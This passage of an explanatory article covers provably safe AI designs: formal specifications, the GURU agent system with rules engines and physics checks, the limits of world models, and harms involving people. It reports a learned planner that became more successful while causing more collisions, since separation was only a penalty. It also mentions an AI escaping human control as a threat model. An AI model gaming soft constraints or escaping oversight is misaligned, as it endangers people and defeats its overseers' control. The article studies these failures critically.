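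None of this ensures that the specification is right. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and an AI could prove that it does. Sha's sorting example avoids this problem by forbidding the fast program to add, delete or alter items, but a person had to think of that rule.

As AI takes over the proofs, Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Her programme is therefore also looking for tools that help people examine both, for example by showing them edge cases and counterexamples. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also help write the specifications, including by inferring an old program's intended behaviour from its code. This could save a lot of work, but if the old code has a bug, the inferred specification might require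 the new program to reproduce it.

### Physics with the final say

GURU, a system of many agents for engineering and plant operation, applies a similar division of authority to physical systems, mostly without formal proofs. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, who develop it at the company MSBAI, assign the work as follows:

1. Learned models propose actions, predict their results and search for better ones.
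2. A rules engine checks each consequential action against written limits. It can block the action, lower its priority, switch to a fallback or call a person.
3. A validated reference, usually an established physics program, confirms the result or rejects it.

The rules engine rejects any proposal that breaks a limit, even if a learned model scores it highly. The agents exchange records that give the type and unit of each quantity, so the rules engine can detect the kind of unit mismatch that destroyed NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter. General-purpose language models mainly translate people's requests into these records and do not determine what counts as safe.

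| Application | Final authority | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating airflow around aircraft | A flow solver and checks on its mesh | 74% of simulations converged, up from 0.75% |
| Operating a program that displays simulations | Running the commands and scoring the outcome | Success rose from 54.7% to 74.7% of attempts |
| Warning of satellite collisions | Orbital physics | The learned risk model scored slightly higher than four alternatives |
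| Keeping aircraft away from falling debris | DAIDALUS, NASA's avoidance software | In a replay of real traffic, acceptable new routes for 8 of 21 affected flights |
| Directing teams of uncrewed aircraft | Written rules and a model-based planner | Arrivals at the target rose from 14.8% to 60.7% during training, in simulation |
| Controlling a small nuclear reactor | Reactor physics | The physics program matched measurements from a test reactor |

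The largest gain was in airflow simulation. The software divides the space around an aircraft into a mesh of small cells, and a simulation converges if its numbers settle. Grosvenor and colleagues ran 100 simulations, with one attempt at each, on aircraft shapes the system had not seen before, but they did not record how many different shapes these included. A new mesh generator with random settings had already raised the share of simulations that converged from 0.75% to 39%, and learned settings raised it to 74%. More than half of the gain therefore came from a better conventional tool.

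The solver also caught errors made by the learned part. In one case, a learned model predicted a 90% chance of success, but the simulation failed. Even when a simulation converges, its answer can differ from the real airflow.

Grosvenor and colleagues tested an older version of the system and found that the written rules improved performance, but less than either learned part did. They measured how much of each aircraft's surface had a fine enough mesh next to it. Turning off the rules lowered this figure from 98% to 85%, a drop of 13 points. Turning off the learned representation lowered it by 23 points, and turning off learned planning lowered it by 18.

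Grosvenor and colleagues claim that in the satellite work their trustworthy design "gives up nothing in accuracy". As evidence, they compare five models by F1, a score that combines missed events and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect model. Theirs scored 0.628 and a language model trained for the task scored 0.622, a difference within the variation between training runs. All five were learned models doing the same job, so the comparison doesn't show how basing the final decision on physics affects accuracy.

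When a constraint is enforced only by a penalty, an agent can get better at its task while breaking the constraint more often, as the aircraft teams did. In one comparison, further training raised the share of simulated missions that succeeded from 56% to 70%, but the share with a collision also rose, from 2.1% to 3.9%. Grosvenor and colleagues say the next step is to make the separation between aircraft a hard constraint, checked by something outside the planner.

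They also measure GURU against five requirements they draw from guidance on nuclear power, aviation, space and national security. GURU does not yet fully meet any of them.

| Requirement | What is missing |
|---|---|
| A validated reference decides | The aircraft teams have no validated vehicle model, and the reactor's final check is still a research target |
| An independent check covers every consequential action | Separation between aircraft is only a cost, and the reactor's check exists only as a design |
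| The system handles unfamiliar inputs and uncertainty | Not every agent can detect unfamiliar inputs and hand over to a fallback |
| A person can override the system | There are prototypes, but the reactor's procedure for calling a person is only a design |
| Developers document the whole life cycle | Nobody has yet mapped the evidence to the relevant aviation standard or US risk framework |

### When the model is wrong

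The main objection to all such designs is that the world model is usually a grey box. A proof that the model is safe applies to the real system only as far as the model fits it.

GURU's prototype reactor controller predicts the reactor's power with a grey-box model, which combines standard equations with constants taken from curves fitted to hundreds of detailed simulations. Grosvenor and colleagues insist that the model is physics and not a learned approximation. The model also has structural error because it gives the whole reactor a single temperature. A proof that this temperature stays below the limit could be valid even if one part of the fuel were far above the limit.

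Grosvenor and colleagues agree that a production controller would need more detailed physics and more validation. In their full design, the controller would use the simple model only within a certified range, and would first test each command on about 100 variations of the physics. This would help when the numbers in the model are uncertain, but if all 100 variations left out the same effect, a dangerous command could pass every test.

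The detailed simulations have better support. For a test reactor called HTR-10, the program predicted that each generation of neutrons would be 1.01369 times as large as the last, and the measured figure was 1.01310. But HTR-10 is a different reactor from the planned one, and the measurement gives little information about how the planned one would respond to a fault.

Even a trusted reference can fail in a situation it was not made for. Grosvenor and colleagues tested DAIDALUS, which is designed to keep aircraft clear of other traffic, in a simulated encounter with falling debris. It turned the aircraft, but the aircraft still came too close to some fragments. A separate planner avoided them, but it was given the exact location where every fragment would fall, which is unrealistic.

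Verified software has the same weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of hardware that the proofs assumed would work correctly. They propose extending the proofs to chips and sensors, and building hardware that reveals tampering.

They also discuss the objection that the world may be too complicated to model accurately. One of their replies is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. LeCun applied the same formula to language models. With ε at 0.1% and 150 steps, the plan is safe with a probability of at least 86%. Raising that to 99% would require an ε of about one in 15,000. The formula is sound, but someone has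 to justify the value of ε, and the evidence will probably come from comparing predictions with measurements. This evidence is weakest for conditions that nobody has measured, which are often the most dangerous.

Another reply is that if an AI could escape human control and carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model. This is less convincing than it sounds, because the guarantee has to cover every plan the AI might try, while the AI needs only one that works. The argument also doesn't apply to accidents, since a controller can flood a room without predicting anything well.

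Their last reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and in a world model they are at least written down. This is hard to dispute. A million miles of safe test driving is evidence about future safety only if conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars. In the tank example, an inspector can read the assumption "at most 0.2 cm per second" and measure the pump to check it.

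### Harms that involve people

People are much harder to model than pumps. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They propose that the world model should list everything a person might do, without estimating the likelihood of each action, and that the verifier should require the AI's proposal to be safe in every case.

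This can make the system too cautious to be useful. The car in the Simplex example needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s. Someone standing on the pavement 40 metres ahead and two metres from the lane could be in front of the car within a second or two. If the world model allows for this, the verifier can't approve that speed on any street with people beside it. The verifier could approve it only if engineers assumed that pedestrians usually stay on the pavement, and the crash in Tempe shows that assumptions about where people walk can fail badly.

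The specification is also harder to write when it concerns people. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Engineers can use a measurable substitute for harm, like the morphine pump's hourly limit. They can also include a neural network that recognises harm, but that network would be as unreadable as a learned guardrail in LeCun's design.

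Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a definition of good behaviour, and that the behaviour of a whole system is sometimes easier to specify than that of its parts. For example, engineers can define a collision in terms of distances, even though nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two versions conflict.

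They also recommend starting with narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A list of forbidden sequences is precise enough for a proof, but the proof would not guarantee that the machine cannot make anything dangerous, because a harmful sequence might be missing from the list. They acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

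Some choices in a specification depend on people's preferences rather than on facts. One of Ammann's examples is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. ARIA has invited research on how the people affected could deliberate over such choices and how to combine their preferences when they disagree.
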